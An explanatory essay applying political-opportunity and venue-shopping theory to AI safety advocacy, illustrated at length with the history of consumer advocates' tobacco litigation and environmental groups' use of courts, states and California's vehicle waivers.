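# How AI safety advocates turned from Washington to states, courts, shareholders and foreign regulators

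## Political opportunity, venues and what counts as a constraint

AI safety advocacy is the effort to make governments and companies guard against serious harm from artificial intelligence. Advocates include researchers, non-profit groups and families who hold an AI product responsible for harm to a child. Their demands range from published safety tests to legal limits on what a company may build or release. In the United States, the federal government is the natural first target because one federal rule can bind every company in the country. Federal officials listened to safety advocates in 2023. By 2025 most had stopped, and the federal government had begun trying to override state laws that advocates had helped pass. Federal officials began to listen again in 2026. Meanwhile, advocates took their demands to state legislatures, courts, shareholder meetings and foreign regulators.

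Consumer, environmental and digital rights groups made the same move in earlier decades. Political scientists and sociologists explain it using the ideas of political opportunity, which concerns when outsiders get a hearing, and venue shopping, which concerns where they seek one.

### Open and closed governments

Political opportunity is how far political institutions and circumstances let outsiders be heard and win. Institutions are called "open" or "closed" depending on whether they allow this. The political scientist Peter Eisinger brought the idea into the study of protest. In *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (1972, final version 1973), he weighed two hypotheses. The first was that people protest most where government shuts them out. The second was that they protest most where government is half open, because they have begun to gain influence and lose patience with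 the pace.

Eisinger and his assistants read local newspapers from May to October 1968 in 43 cities of between 100,000 and one million people, and found 120 protests against local government. He deliberately excluded riots, though later summaries often say he studied them. Of the 17 cities with an elected mayor, 11 had three or more protests, compared with 8 of the 26 with an appointed manager. Black residents protested more where their share of council seats came closer to their share of the population. Elected mayors and proportionate representation are both marks of an open government. But protest was also more common where crime was higher, which Eisinger took as a sign that government was failing to respond, and where fewer residents held managerial jobs, which he took as a sign of concentrated power. He concluded that protest was most common where access to government was mixed.

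Eisinger's evidence is weaker than the idea's later fame suggests. Three features of city government together accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in protest, and larger cities had more protest. His data covered a single summer, so he could only infer that protest comes as a government opens up. Officials met or spoke with the protesters in 58 per cent of cases but made concessions in only 15 per cent.

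Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compares movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. It distinguishes how open a state is to demands from how able it is to carry out its decisions. According to Meyer's *Protest and Political Opportunities* (2004), Kitschelt found that openness shapes tactics, since movements confront states that block them and work through the channels of states that let them in. The state's capacity shapes what movements get. For example, a legislature might hear from advocates every week and then pass a law that no agency has the staff to enforce.

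Meyer admires the scheme's clarity but thinks it oversimplifies a lot. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, compared anti-nuclear movements in 18 countries and found that the opportunities that mattered varied with the goal. De Moor and Wahlström (2022), in *Environmental Movements and Their Political Context*, argue that a state's capacity to act shaped the strategy of climate protests in the late 2010s as well as their results.

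Losing access to policymakers affects groups differently. Meyer suggests that marginal groups need an opening before they can mobilise, whereas well-established ones, such as the largely middle-class environmental and peace movements, may protest only once officials exclude them. American campaigners against nuclear weapons drew their widest support when government policy was most hostile and they seemed to have little influence inside government, which was also when they were least likely to get the policy they wanted. Loss of access can therefore bring more activity but fewer results, so counts of rallies or headlines don't show whether a campaign is changing policy.

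### Can the idea be wrong?

Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, argue that if political opportunity means anything that helps people act together, then the claim that movements arise when they have an opportunity is true by definition, while a narrower definition based on a short list of political conditions doesn't fit the cases. The sociologist Doug McAdam had proposed such a list: the openness of the political system, the stability of alliances among elites, the presence of elite allies, and the state's capacity and readiness to repress. Other contributors to the book in which he proposed it had to add their own factors.

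They also point to movements that grew as opportunities shrank. The gay rights movement took off after the Stonewall riot of June 1969, months after Richard Nixon took office, ending a long run of liberal Democratic dominance in presidential politics.

The charge of circularity also applies when political opportunity theory is used to explain AI safety advocacy. If every turn to the states is taken as proof that Washington had closed to advocates, the theory cannot be proved wrong.

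Some defenders of the concept reply that researchers should specify it in advance. Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, ask them to state which conditions count as an opening, for which group, and for what outcome, and then to check. This answers the first half of the objection better than the second, since the right conditions still differ from one movement to the next. For AI safety, a workable definition might count Washington as open when federal officials with power over AI companies meet safety advocates and adopt, or at least keep, some of the rules they asked for, and as closed when officials refuse to meet them or repeal those rules. This definition doesn't depend on what advocates do next, so if Washington closed and they didn't move to other venues, that would count against the theory.

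### Two tests with data

Meyer and Minkoff applied their own advice to the American civil rights movement from 1955 to 1985. They examined which political conditions were associated with three yearly outcomes: the number of protests, the number of new civil rights organisations, and the budget of the federal Commission on Civil Rights, which they used as a proxy for policy. They separated lasting conditions, such as the rate of Black voter registration, from signals that activists could read, such as a mention of civil rights in the president's annual address.

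All three outcomes increased under a Democratic president, with a protest rate 76 per cent higher. Other openings were associated with less protest. The protest rate fell as civil rights funding rose, and it was about 15 per cent lower for each additional Black member of Congress, perhaps because activists now had more conventional routes to influence. More protest was associated with a larger civil rights budget. So the conditions that help people mobilise differ from those that help them win, and some wins reduce mobilisation.

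Thirty-one yearly observations are few for a dozen explanatory factors, though. In *Opportunity for Whom* (2008), Ramos objected that Meyer and Minkoff mostly compared lasting conditions with outcomes in the same year, which shows that the two move together but not which came first. His own study of Aboriginal mobilisation in Canada, which allowed for delays, found that resources had the most consistent influence.

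The second test is closer to lawmaking. *Where and How Do Movements Matter*, a 2006 working paper, covers the American environmental movement from 1961 to 1990. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy took 482 movement events from the *New York Times* and sorted them into "insider" work, such as lawsuits and press conferences, and "outsider" protest. They also tracked 608 national organisations. They compared both with the yearly numbers of congressional hearings and laws on the environment, controlling for public opinion, media attention, pollution and party control.

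Years with more organisations tended to have more hearings, and years with more hearings tended to be followed by years with more laws. The movement had no reliable direct effect on the number of laws, except that more passed in years that combined a lot of insider work with a lot of protest.

Johnson and colleagues found that in closed periods, here meaning years when Democrats were weaker in Washington, organisations and insider work did less to bring about hearings than when allies held power. But protest was associated with more new laws in closed periods than in open ones. Either protest works better when allies are out of office or it backfires when they are in, and the researchers say their data cannot settle which. The second explanation is much less encouraging for a group that has just lost its allies in government. Other reasons for caution are that newspapers report marches more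 readily than quiet lobbying, Congress paid unusual attention to the environment in the period studied, and the count of laws includes weak ones.

Both tests measure what governments produce, such as budgets, hearings and statutes, rather than what companies do. A firm may carry on much as before under any of them.

### Choosing a venue

A venue is an institution with authority over an issue, such as a legislature, court, regulator, standards body or shareholder meeting. Venue shopping means choosing, or moving to, the venue most likely to grant a demand. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the idea in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), where they tied venues to the way people picture an issue. Officials who think of a practice as farming will treat it differently from officials who think of it as a health hazard. Advocates can try to change how officials in their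 current venue see the issue, or move to a venue where officials already see it as they do, though the new venue may still be unreceptive.

Sarah Pralle doubted that groups choose venues so freely. In a 2003 study of Canadian forest campaigns, she stressed structural barriers and the culture and ideology of leaders, who grow attached to certain venues and miss openings elsewhere.

In *The Adaptive Venue Shopping Framework*, Ley and Weber (2015) focus on new groups, which usually face richer and better-connected opponents. They argue that a new group weighs its own political, legal and technical resources, then its opponents' resources, and then how accessible each venue is, meaning how firmly opponents control it and how well the group's framing of the issue is received there. The group's first choice is often wrong, so it needs to learn from the failure and bring new allies and evidence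 to the next venue.

The study examines a dispute over smoke from grass-seed farms in Idaho and Washington State. In Idaho, where farmers dominated the legislature, Safe Air for Everyone went to federal court in 2002 and lost because the judge held that burnt crop residue was not waste under federal law. But the case had built a public record of the harm and brought in experienced environmental lawyers, who found a flaw in the state's clean air plan. A second federal case succeeded, and in 2008 the legislature unanimously approved a negotiated settlement. In Washington State, five years of talks with growers collapsed in 1995. Campaigners then turned to the county air board and the state environment agency at the same time, and the agency ended the burning of bluegrass fields in 1998.

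Both groups eventually won, so these cases don't show how often a change of venue fails. Ley and Weber offer their findings as hypotheses for others to test.

### Who can override a rule, and who can sue

The Washington dispute also shows how a higher level of government can undo a win in one venue. In 1995 the growers persuaded the state legislature to take away the county board's power over when farmers could burn. The board still controlled how many acres they burned, and used that power to phase out burning. Congress can limit states in a similar way through preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. If Congress sets a "floor", states may go further, as many do with the minimum wage, but a "ceiling" prevents this. Companies that face different rules in different states tend to want a ceiling, and a single vote for a weak one can undo years of state campaigning.

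Each state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who is usually elected and can sue companies on the public's behalf. Attorneys general often rely on broad consumer protection laws, so they can sue over a new product before any legislature has passed a law about it. They can also pool their cases across states. Attorneys general give advocates a venue that a hostile Congress or White House does not control.

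A private right of action lets injured people, not only officials, sue under a statute. Without one, enforcement depends on whether officials are willing to act. Companies often fight this clause harder than the statute's duties because it lets a single family and its lawyer start a case.

### Three kinds of constraint

Movements have many kinds of effects, including the budget shifts, changes in public support and media coverage that Kolb mentions in *Protest and Opportunities*. A constraint is a narrower kind of effect, one that a company would have avoided if it had been free to.

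A constraint on a company can be disclosure, cost or changed conduct. Disclosure means the company has to publish information it would have kept to itself, or hand it to officials or a court. Cost covers damages, fines, legal fees, compliance staff and delay. Changed conduct means the company builds, sells or runs something differently, by withdrawing a product, adding a safeguard or dropping a practice. One event can bring all three, but one need not lead to another, since a rich company may pay a large settlement without changing its conduct.

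Two questions apply to every campaign, old or new.

The first test is whether the company acted differently than it otherwise would have. Nobody observes that alternative directly, so the evidence has to come from things like the company's earlier plans, its behaviour in places where the rule does not apply, and the behaviour of rivals the rule does not cover. A promise to do what the company was already doing fails this test.

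The second question is whether advocacy helped bring the change about, even if it was not the only cause. Meyer and Minkoff describe two opposite mistakes: leaving activists out of the explanation, and crediting them with every policy change when wider social shifts produced both the movement and the policy. Useful evidence includes who drafted the clause, who brought the suit, and whether the officials involved were already moving that way.

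Brightdesk, a hypothetical company, sells a homework chatbot. A parents' group cannot get a meeting in Congress, so it goes to its state legislature, which passes a law requiring such companies to publish their safety test results. Brightdesk publishes them, spends two million dollars on compliance and switches the chatbot off after midnight for users under 16. The disclosure is a constraint because the company had never published a test before and still publishes none for its products abroad. The compliance cost is also a constraint. The midnight cut-off is not, because a memo written a year before the bill shows that Brightdesk had already planned it to satisfy an insurer.

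On the second question, advocacy contributed to the law's passage but was not the only cause. The group wrote the disclosure clause, as the bill's sponsor confirms, but the bill was stuck until a newspaper investigation won the last few votes. If Congress later enacts a ceiling that voids the state law, and Brightdesk takes its results down within a month, the constraint has ended. The quick removal would be strong evidence that the company had been publishing against its will.

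## Consumer advocates from 1978 to 1998: injury suits and state attorneys general

American consumer groups lost much of their influence in Washington between 1978 and 1980. Over the next two decades they made their biggest gains through state attorneys general and the courts. In 1998 the attorneys general negotiated a settlement with the cigarette companies, the largest that states had ever jointly won.

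### How Washington closed

Ralph Nader, a lawyer who became famous in 1965 for attacking the safety of a General Motors car, had built a network of consumer groups during a decade of new federal laws on car safety, packaging and credit. The groups' main unmet demand was a federal consumer protection agency that would argue the consumer's side before other agencies and in court but would have no power to regulate.

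Congress came close to creating a federal consumer office several times, as Cohen (2010) recounts in *Is It Time for Another Round of Consumer Protection?* The Senate passed a version of the bill by 74 votes to 4 in 1970, the House passed versions in the next two Congresses, and both chambers passed one in 1975. Each failed because the other chamber did not pass it or because President Gerald Ford threatened a veto. Jimmy Carter, who became president in 1977, supported the bill. By then it was modest, and the new office would have expired after five years (Voteview, *Key Vote 95th Congress*). The House rejected the bill on 8 February 1978 by 227 votes to 189.

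More than 400 companies and trade associations had joined a working group against the bill. Mark Green described their methods in the *Washington Post* article *Why the House Voted Down the Consumer Bill* (1978). The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, hired a press service to send 3,800 newspapers ready-made editorials and cartoons that did not name a business lobby as their source. About 2,000 appeared in print. The US Chamber of Commerce publicised a poll in which 81 per cent of Americans opposed a new consumer agency, but the question had asked about adding one "on top of all the other agencies". The pollster Louis Harris found 55 per cent in favour and 28 per cent against.

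Green, who had lobbied for the bill, blamed campaign money in *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency's Defeat*, as did Nader. Some House members blamed Nader, saying his pressure had put them off. The timing supports Green's view that lobbying changed votes. Party leaders postponed the vote from November 1977 to February, and ten members who had promised support in November did not vote for the bill. Democrats held the White House and both chambers throughout, so having allies in office was not enough for consumer advocates to win in Washington.

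Congress turned next on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In 1978, after three advocacy groups petitioned it, the FTC proposed to ban television advertising aimed at children too young to understand that ads are meant to sell, and to limit advertising of sugary food to older children. A *Washington Post* editorial said this would turn the agency into "a great national nanny". Michael Pertschuk, who chaired the FTC at the time, said in his 1981 lecture *Stoning the National Nanny* that the editorial took away his best political defence, that he was protecting families. He also admitted neglecting the members of Congress who controlled the agency's budget. Funeral directors, used-car dealers and other businesses also complained about the agency. In 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, which briefly shut it down, and barred it from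 issuing the children's rule on the grounds that the advertising was unfair.

Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau at the time, argues in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (2004) that lobbying alone cannot explain such a harsh reaction, because many people thought the proposal went much too far. The FTC's own staff recommended dropping it in 1981. They had concluded that children aged six and under cannot evaluate advertising, but they could not find a workable rule to protect them.

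Ronald Reagan, who had attacked the consumer agency in newspaper columns in 1975, became president in 1981. Under him the FTC concentrated on outright fraud and showed less interest in national advertisers' claims. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, one of the three groups behind the children's petition, responded by sending its FTC complaints to the states as well. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Say Federal Agency Is No Longer Doing Adequate Job* (1986), states acted on several of these complaints. State officials also persuaded Kraft to stop advertising Cheez Whiz as "real cheese", and soft drink companies to withdraw misleading claims about their sweeteners.

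The FTC's acting chairman denied that anything had changed and said the agency was bringing about as many cases as before. Commissioner Patricia Bailey thought the number of cases mattered less than advertisers' sense that nobody was watching them. According to Provost's *The Politics of Consumer Protection* (2006), scholars generally accept that the federal retreat led to stronger state enforcement.

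### How attorneys general sue together

States had started to cooperate before Reagan took office. In the late 1970s General Motors put Chevrolet engines into Oldsmobiles, a brand it had advertised as having its own engine. Only the FTC can enforce the federal law against deceptive practices, so the states could not sue under it. Wiggin and Dana's *Remarks NAAG Eastern Region Meeting* (2023), the recollections of a lawyer who worked on the case for Connecticut, describes how each state sued in its own courts under its own consumer law, and several states chose representatives for a single negotiating team.

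Attorneys general still work in much the same way. A group of states investigates a company together, sharing staff and evidence. A few of them negotiate for the rest, and the company accepts the same terms in every state that signs. A national company often finds it easier to change its practices everywhere than state by state. Food companies that settled in the late 1980s and early 1990s agreed to change their advertising nationwide, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions*. By 2021 these groups were reaching 25 to 35 settlements a year. After the credit agency Equifax exposed the data of nearly 150 million people in 2017, fifty attorneys general obtained $425 million for consumers, $175 million for the states and an overhaul of the company's security. Attorneys general have since sued technology companies including Meta and OpenAI.

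State attorneys general also have unusual freedom from the rest of their state's government. They do not always need money from the legislature, because private lawyers may prepare a case for a contingency fee, a share of the winnings (Derthick 2001, *Federalism and the Politics of Tobacco*). After Mike Moore of Mississippi sued the tobacco industry in 1994, the governor went to court to stop him and lost.

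### Why smokers lost and states did not

By then smokers had been suing cigarette companies for four decades. Levin (1987), in *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation*, counted nearly 300 suits since the 1950s, and the companies boasted that they had never lost a verdict or paid to settle. Their main defence was "assumption of risk", the principle that people who knowingly take a risk cannot make someone else pay for the result. Jurors tended to agree that smokers had made their own choice. Each smoker also had to prove that cigarettes had caused his or her illness, against companies that could afford to drive up the cost of the case. Guardino and Daynard quote an outside lawyer for R.J. Reynolds who said the company had won by making the other side spend all its money.

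A private lawyer suggested that Moore get around these obstacles by making the state the injured party. Mississippi helped to pay for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people, so it was paying to treat diseases caused by smoking. The companies could not defend themselves by saying that the state had chosen to smoke.

Moore and his private partner, Richard Scruggs, filed in a chancery court, where a judge decides without a jury, because a poll had suggested that a jury would probably side with the companies. Scruggs had commissioned the poll in four counties, and the result was the same after the pollster removed everyone hostile to lawsuits in general. The judge later ruled that the companies could not argue that smoking had saved the state money, whether through tobacco taxes or because smokers died early.

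In 1994 Florida's legislature abolished the assumption-of-risk defence in Medicaid suits brought by the state and allowed the state to prove its losses with statistics, without identifying individual patients. A plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted the text, and legislators attached it to an obscure bill and passed it without debate. In the summer of 1997 the tobacco companies settled with Mississippi for $3.6 billion and with Florida for $11.3 billion. Texas and Minnesota settled later.

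Meanwhile, the tobacco companies' internal papers were becoming public, some because they were stolen and others because courts ordered the companies to hand them over. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, released R.J. Reynolds files about the youth market. In Minnesota, the companies fought to the US Supreme Court to keep 39,000 documents secret and lost. The Associated Press's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers researchers consulted* describes a 1969 letter in which R.J. Reynolds's research director discussed removing reports from the files to protect the company in lawsuits, though nothing shown in court on the day the article covers suggested that anyone had done so.

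Advocates had foreseen some of this. Richard Daynard, a law professor who founded the Tobacco Products Liability Project in the 1980s, had argued that lawsuits could raise the price of cigarettes and force tobacco companies to release embarrassing documents. Derthick gives most of the credit for the state suits to private injury lawyers who wanted revenge for years of defeats, and a smaller share to the activists who supported them.

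### The deal that failed and the one that held

In April 1997 the companies opened secret talks with a group of attorneys general. They reached a deal by 20 June, but it depended on Congress because the companies wanted protection from future lawsuits and the attorneys general wanted the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate cigarettes. Senator John McCain turned the deal into a bill and toughened it to satisfy anti-smoking leaders, including a former surgeon general and a former head of the FDA. The companies then withdrew their support and paid for an advertising campaign against the bill, which died in 1998.

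The attorneys general went back to the companies and settled for less. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* lists the parts of the bill they lost, which would have reserved $2.5 billion a year for tobacco control and fined the companies up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall by 30 per cent in five years and 60 per cent in ten. Advocates who held out for a stronger law went without one for more than a decade, although Congress used the bill's language when it gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009.

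Forty-six states and several territories signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette companies in November 1998. Together with the four earlier state settlements, it committed the industry to pay about $246 billion over 25 years. The companies gave up billboards, cartoon characters, advertising aimed at under-18s and brand names on merchandise. They also agreed to stop lobbying against certain laws to curb youth smoking and to open millions of internal documents to the public. The agreement thus imposed all three kinds of constraint: disclosure, cost and changed conduct. But it still allowed the Marlboro cowboy and advertising in newspapers, magazines and shops, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA)*.

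The cartoon ban is good evidence that the states' settlement changed the companies' behavior. The FTC had brought its own case against R.J. Reynolds over its cartoon mascot, Joe Camel. Beales reports that the agency dropped the case in January 1999 because the settlement had already banned the character.

### What changed afterwards

The average price of a pack of cigarettes, adjusted for inflation, rose from $1.75 in 1993 to $3.60 in 2002, according to *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model*. The model assumes that a 10 per cent price rise cuts smoking by about 6 per cent among 14- to 17-year-olds but by only 1 per cent among people aged 35 to 64. This larger effect on teenagers is why campaigners welcomed higher prices. Many states also raised cigarette taxes in the same years, so the settlement accounts for only part of the increase.

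Teenage smoking later fell steeply. *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth* treats the settlement as the start of a period that combined marketing limits, publicly funded campaigns and other new policies. The settlement's own effect is therefore hard to isolate. Adult smoking rates had already fallen by roughly half between the mid-1960s and the early 1990s, before any state sued. The marketing limits also left gaps, and *Protobacco Media Exposure and Youth Susceptibility to Smoking Cigarettes* found that young Americans still saw smoking promoted in films and on television.

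Critics objected that smokers bore the cost. The companies covered it by raising prices everywhere, including in states that had not yet settled. The agreement also protected the companies that signed it from new competitors, which Derthick describes as turning the industry into a cartel.

Nationally, states then spent only about 9 per cent of the money on preventing smoking. Illinois put 72 per cent of its tobacco funds for 2001 into property tax relief, and North Dakota put 45 per cent into water projects and flood control. Spending so little on prevention probably led to more deaths, since *Patterns in first and daily cigarette initiation among youth and young adults* cites evidence that higher state spending on tobacco control between 2002 and 2008 helped to reduce how many young people took up smoking.

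The settlement also gave states a reason to want cigarette sales to continue, because the payments they receive shrink as sales fall. In 2002 Washington State sold 29.2 per cent of its future payments to a public body, the Tobacco Settlement Authority, which borrowed against them. After that, a sudden collapse in smoking would have hurt the authority's lenders as well as the cigarette companies.

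Derthick's main objection is that officials and private lawyers made national policy without any legislature voting on it. In five polls from 1997, between 64 and 76 per cent of respondents said smokers were mainly to blame for their own illnesses. Supporters of the suits replied that Congress had failed to act because of the industry's political power.

### Why the method worked for tobacco

The states won even though some of their cases were weak. Judges had dismissed the suits in Indiana and Idaho and thrown out Washington State's Medicaid claim, and no state's case had reached a jury verdict. But the companies faced more than forty suits at once, and a few large defeats could have ruined them. Once four states had won billions, other attorneys general could hardly explain to voters why they had not claimed a share. Six states that had never sued also signed the agreement.

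Cases were also stronger when the companies could not blame the plaintiff for choosing to smoke. In 1997 the companies settled with about 60,000 nonsmoking flight attendants who had breathed smoke at work. They paid $300 million for a research foundation and agreed to support a ban on smoking on flights. Smokers began to win more often after a Florida jury found in 1999 that cigarettes were addictive and caused 20 diseases, and that the companies had conspired to hide the dangers. The state's supreme court later allowed individual smokers to rely on those findings without proving them again, and by the end of 2013 smokers had won 71 of 105 such trials.

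Cities tried to repeat the method against gun makers. From the autumn of 1998, 39 municipalities and one state sued for damages and for changes in how companies sold guns. Within two years judges had dismissed the suits in Chicago, Cincinnati, Miami and Bridgeport, while those from Boston, Cleveland and a group of California cities and counties went ahead. State governments mostly stayed out, so the gun makers never faced the mass of state claims that had pushed the cigarette companies to negotiate.

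## Environmental groups from 1981 to 2021: courts, states, shareholders and foreign judges

Environmental groups lost access to the White House under Ronald Reagan, under George W. Bush and in Donald Trump's first term. They were better placed than the consumer movement because Congress had already passed most of the laws they needed. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit pollution. Both let citizens sue companies that broke the limits, and the agency if it neglected its duties. Klyza and Sousa, in *Beyond Gridlock in American Environmental Policy*, argue that Congress has since been too divided to pass major new environmental laws or undo the old ones, while the fight moved to states, courts and agencies.

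### Citizen suits under Reagan

Reagan put critics of environmental regulation in charge of it. Anne Gorsuch, who headed the EPA until 1983, cut its budget by about a fifth. Johnson and colleagues describe a systematic weakening of enforcement. Meanwhile, the Sierra Club, one of the largest environmental groups, nearly doubled its membership between 1980 and 1983, and activists kept founding new organisations at a high rate throughout the decade.

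Some of the larger groups took over part of the EPA's enforcement work. A factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit and must regularly report what it discharges. The law that requires this also lets private parties sue violators. From 1982 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and its allies compared the reports with the permits and sued companies whose own figures showed violations. Fines went to the US Treasury, but the losing company usually had to pay the group's legal fees, which helped finance the next case.

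In 1984 the NRDC and the Chesapeake Bay Foundation sued Gwaltney, a Virginia meat packer that had repeatedly violated its water pollution permit since 1981, and a judge fined the company about $1.3 million. Gwaltney had reported its last violation a few weeks before the suit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that citizens could not sue under the Clean Water Act over violations that were entirely in the past, so a company could escape a citizen suit by cleaning up before it was filed. The NRDC also lost *Chevron* (1984), a challenge to an EPA rule that made it easier for factories to add new sources of pollution. The Supreme Court told judges in that case to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. For the next forty years the principle helped whichever party controlled the agencies.

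### Massachusetts v. EPA

In 1999, while Bill Clinton was president, a group of private organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. In 2001 George W. Bush abandoned a campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. His EPA refused the petition in 2003, and the organisations went to court along with Massachusetts and other states. The demand for regulation therefore predated the Bush administration, but the petition's refusal led to the lawsuit.

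The EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases for two reasons, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). It said that the Clean Air Act gave it no power over climate change, and that using such power would be unwise anyway while the science was uncertain and the president preferred voluntary measures. Ten states and six trade associations supported the agency. The environmental groups lost in the appeals court but won in the Supreme Court by five votes to four in April 2007.

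The majority held that greenhouse gases fit the Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. The EPA could decline to regulate them only if it found that they did not contribute to climate change or reasonably explained why it could not decide whether they did. It could not cite the president's other priorities as a reason to decline.

The states mattered because a federal court hears only parties who have suffered a concrete injury. Massachusetts owned coastline that the rising sea was already covering, and the majority gave weight to its position as a sovereign state. Once one petitioner had met this requirement, the Court could decide the case for all of them. The 13 private groups might not have got a hearing on their own.

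The ruling did not force the EPA to regulate, and Bush left office without a decision. In December 2009, under Barack Obama, the agency made the necessary finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare.

### How California's car rule became a national one

The Clean Air Act bars every state except California from setting its own limits on emissions from new cars. California, which regulated cars before Congress did, may set stricter limits if the EPA grants it a waiver. Other states may then copy California's limits.

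In 2002 California passed the first American law to limit greenhouse gases from cars. The Bluewater Network, a small environmental group, had proposed it. According to CCJ's *Obama seeks higher CAFE standards, EPA review of clean car law*, the law would have cut emissions by 30 per cent by 2016, starting with 2009 models. About a dozen states decided to copy it. Carmakers sued in several courts, arguing that only the federal government could regulate fuel economy, and lost in Vermont and California in 2007. But California still needed a waiver from the EPA, which it had requested in 2005. The EPA refused in December 2007 (Congressional Research Service, 2009). The agency's spokesman objected to "a patchwork of other states" following a different rule.

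The patchwork consisted of only two standards, the federal one and California's. But each state that copied California's rule would check a carmaker's average emissions on the vehicles sold there. Suppose the limit is 300 grams of carbon dioxide a mile, and a company sells equal numbers of vehicles in two of these states. Its average is 280 grams in the first state, where buyers prefer small cars, and 320 in the second, where they prefer pickup trucks. The company breaks the rule in the second state, although its average across both is exactly 300. To comply, it might have to ration trucks in the second state but not in the first.

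Before taking office in January 2009, Obama had signalled that he would grant the waiver. In May the White House, California and the carmakers settled the dispute through letters of commitment. General Motors (2009) promised to suspend its lawsuits at once, to drop them when California had changed its rules, and not to contest the waiver. The California Air Resources Board (2009), the state's air pollution regulator, agreed that for models up to 2011, companies could average their emissions across California and all the states that had copied its rules. For models from 2012 to 2016, any car that met the new EPA standard would count as meeting California's. California kept the right to set its own rules later.

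The national standard had the same 2016 emissions target that California had wanted but started more slowly. Because it covered all fifty states, it was expected to produce a larger total cut. Under the deal, average fuel economy would rise from 27.5 to 39 miles per gallon for cars and from 23.1 to 30 for light trucks, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *President Forges Common Ground with Diverse Regional Interests on Climate Security*.

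The political scientist David Vogel named this kind of spread the "California effect" in 1995. When a large market adopts a strict rule, a company may find it cheaper to make one product for everyone than two versions. A company that already has to meet the strict rule may also want rivals elsewhere to face the same costs, and may drop its opposition to a wider law.

The carmakers wanted a uniform rule, but that does not explain why they accepted a strict one, since a single weak rule would have suited them better. Freeman (2011), who had worked on the policy in the White House, attributes the deal in *The Obama Administration's National Auto Policy* to a new administration, an industry in crisis, the 2007 Supreme Court ruling and exhaustion after thirty years of fighting over fuel economy. General Motors relied on federal loans to survive and filed for bankruptcy two weeks after sending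 its letter. Congress had already required an average of at least 35 miles per gallon by 2020, so part of the improvement would have come anyway, but later.

With that reservation, the deal passes both tests of a constraint. Carmakers had spent years in court trying to stop the rule, which is good evidence that they would have avoided it if they could. Environmental groups had proposed the state law and filed the petition that led to the Supreme Court ruling, though it took a president and a financial crisis to get the companies to negotiate.

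Carmakers agreed in 2011 to a second set of standards, for models up to 2025, but changed their minds when Trump took office. Freeman (2017), in *Don’t Roll Back the Vehicle Fuel Standards*, accused the industry of wanting to "renege". The administration went further than many companies had wanted. According to a timeline by Harvard Law School's environmental and energy programme (Harvard EELP, 2024), the EPA withdrew California's waiver in September 2019. In March 2020 the EPA and the transport department cut the required yearly improvement in fuel economy from 5 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

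The carmakers now faced years of litigation over which rule applied. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW hedged by promising California that their cars nationwide would meet a standard between Obama's and Trump's. General Motors and Toyota joined the lawsuit on Trump's side, though General Motors withdrew once Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. The companies did want a single rule, but which one they backed depended on who they thought would win.

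Biden's EPA restored the waiver in 2022. In 2025 Congress voided three of California's later waivers under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority cancel recent agency rules. Harvard EELP reports that California sued the EPA in June 2026 for trying to make four more waivers subject to the same procedure.

### State carbon laws and a failed federal bill

Two other state policies from the Bush years needed no federal permission. A 2006 California law required the state to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2020, and the state met that target four years early. In 2010 two Texas oil refiners, Valero and Tesoro, paid for much of a ballot campaign to suspend the law, but voters rejected the proposal by a wide margin.

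In 2009 ten north-eastern states started a carbon market for power plants, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. The states set a limit on total emissions that falls over time and auction permits to pollute, so each tonne costs the plant's owner money. Emissions from these plants have since fallen by about half, but cheap natural gas was also replacing coal across the country, so the market caused only part of the drop. A governor can withdraw a state from the market, as New Jersey's did in 2011, and that state did not return until 2020.

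The movement made its biggest effort to win a new federal law while Washington was receptive. Large environmental groups and several dozen chief executives backed a bill for a national carbon market, which passed the House in 2009 and failed in the Senate in 2010. *Climate of Change* (Engler and Engler, 2013) reports that its backers had offered to expand offshore drilling and to end the EPA's power to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. If that bargain had succeeded, the movement would have given up what it won in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Instead, Obama's officials relied on that power. In *Changing Climate Change, 2009-2016* (2018), Cass Sunstein, who oversaw regulation in the White House, credits existing statutes and "the aid of market forces" with large cuts in emissions.

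Local campaigners did better than the lobbyists. During Obama's first term they blocked more than a hundred proposed coal plants, many in the South and Midwest. Engler and Engler cite a journalist's estimate that this limited future emissions almost as much as the failed bill would have. The Englers favour grassroots organising, and some of the plants would probably have lost out to cheap gas anyway.

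### Attorneys general against the first Trump administration

Between 2017 and 2021, Democratic attorneys general filed well over a hundred joint lawsuits against the federal government, many of them about the environment. They relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets judges strike down an agency's decision if the agency skipped required steps or gave no adequate reason. New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity tracked court challenges to the Trump administration's rules and found that the administration lost or backed down in nearly four out of five. Earlier administrations had won most such cases.

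That loss rate covers every policy area and includes cases that environmental groups and others brought without the states. Many defeats were procedural, so an agency could try again with a better explanation. But delay helped the movement a lot. In July 2017, for example, a federal appeals court stopped the EPA from suspending a rule that made oil and gas companies look for methane leaks, so the companies had to comply in the meantime. On the last full day of Trump's term, the same court threw out his replacement for Obama's power plant rule.

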